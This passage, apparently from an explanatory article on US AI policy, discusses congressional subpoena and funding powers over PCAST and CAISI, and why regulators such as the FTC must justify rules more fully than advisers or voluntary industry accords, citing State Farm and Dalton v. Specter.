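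Officials could ignore both letters without penalty, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not issue subpoenas. From January, committees under Democratic control will be able to subpoena the task force's charter, CAISI's unpublished assessments and any ethics waivers for PCAST's members. Trump could claim executive privilege over advice he received, though the claim would be weaker for an official's conversations with a company. Disputes over subpoenas can also outlast the issue that prompted them. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

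Congress may be able to act faster through funding. The Energy Department pays for PCAST with money that Congress provides, and lawmakers could make that money conditional on public meetings. They could also establish CAISI in law and require it to publish. The president would have to sign either measure, but a condition in a large spending bill is harder to veto than a separate bill.

### What a regulator has to explain

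A regulator has to explain a policy far more fully than an adviser who recommends it. If the FTC had the authority to make every frontier developer hire an outside auditor, it would have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons for its final decision. Developers could then ask a court to cancel the rule, and the court would check whether the FTC had adequately explained it. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), when it rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency responsible had not adequately explained why it dropped airbags as an option.

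The administration used the Accord to get six companies to promise outside auditors, without a public proposal or any published evidence. Because the companies had formally agreed and there was no order, neither a company that privately disliked the idea nor a critic who thought the auditors would be too weak had anything to challenge.

Advice is even harder to challenge in court. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review an expert commission's recommendations on closing military bases, partly because the president made the final decision. The same reasoning would shield PCAST's study from review, however poor its evidence. Regulators also face stricter rules on outside work than advisers do. An FTC commissioner may not hold another job, whereas a PCAST member can run a company such as Meta while serving.

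These duties slow regulators down. An FTC rule can take years, and a new model may be obsolete in months. Formal power also does not always come with these duties. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave few reasons and was largely shielded from court review. But it was a signed order that identified the official and the law he was acting under, and a House committee was asking questions about it within weeks.
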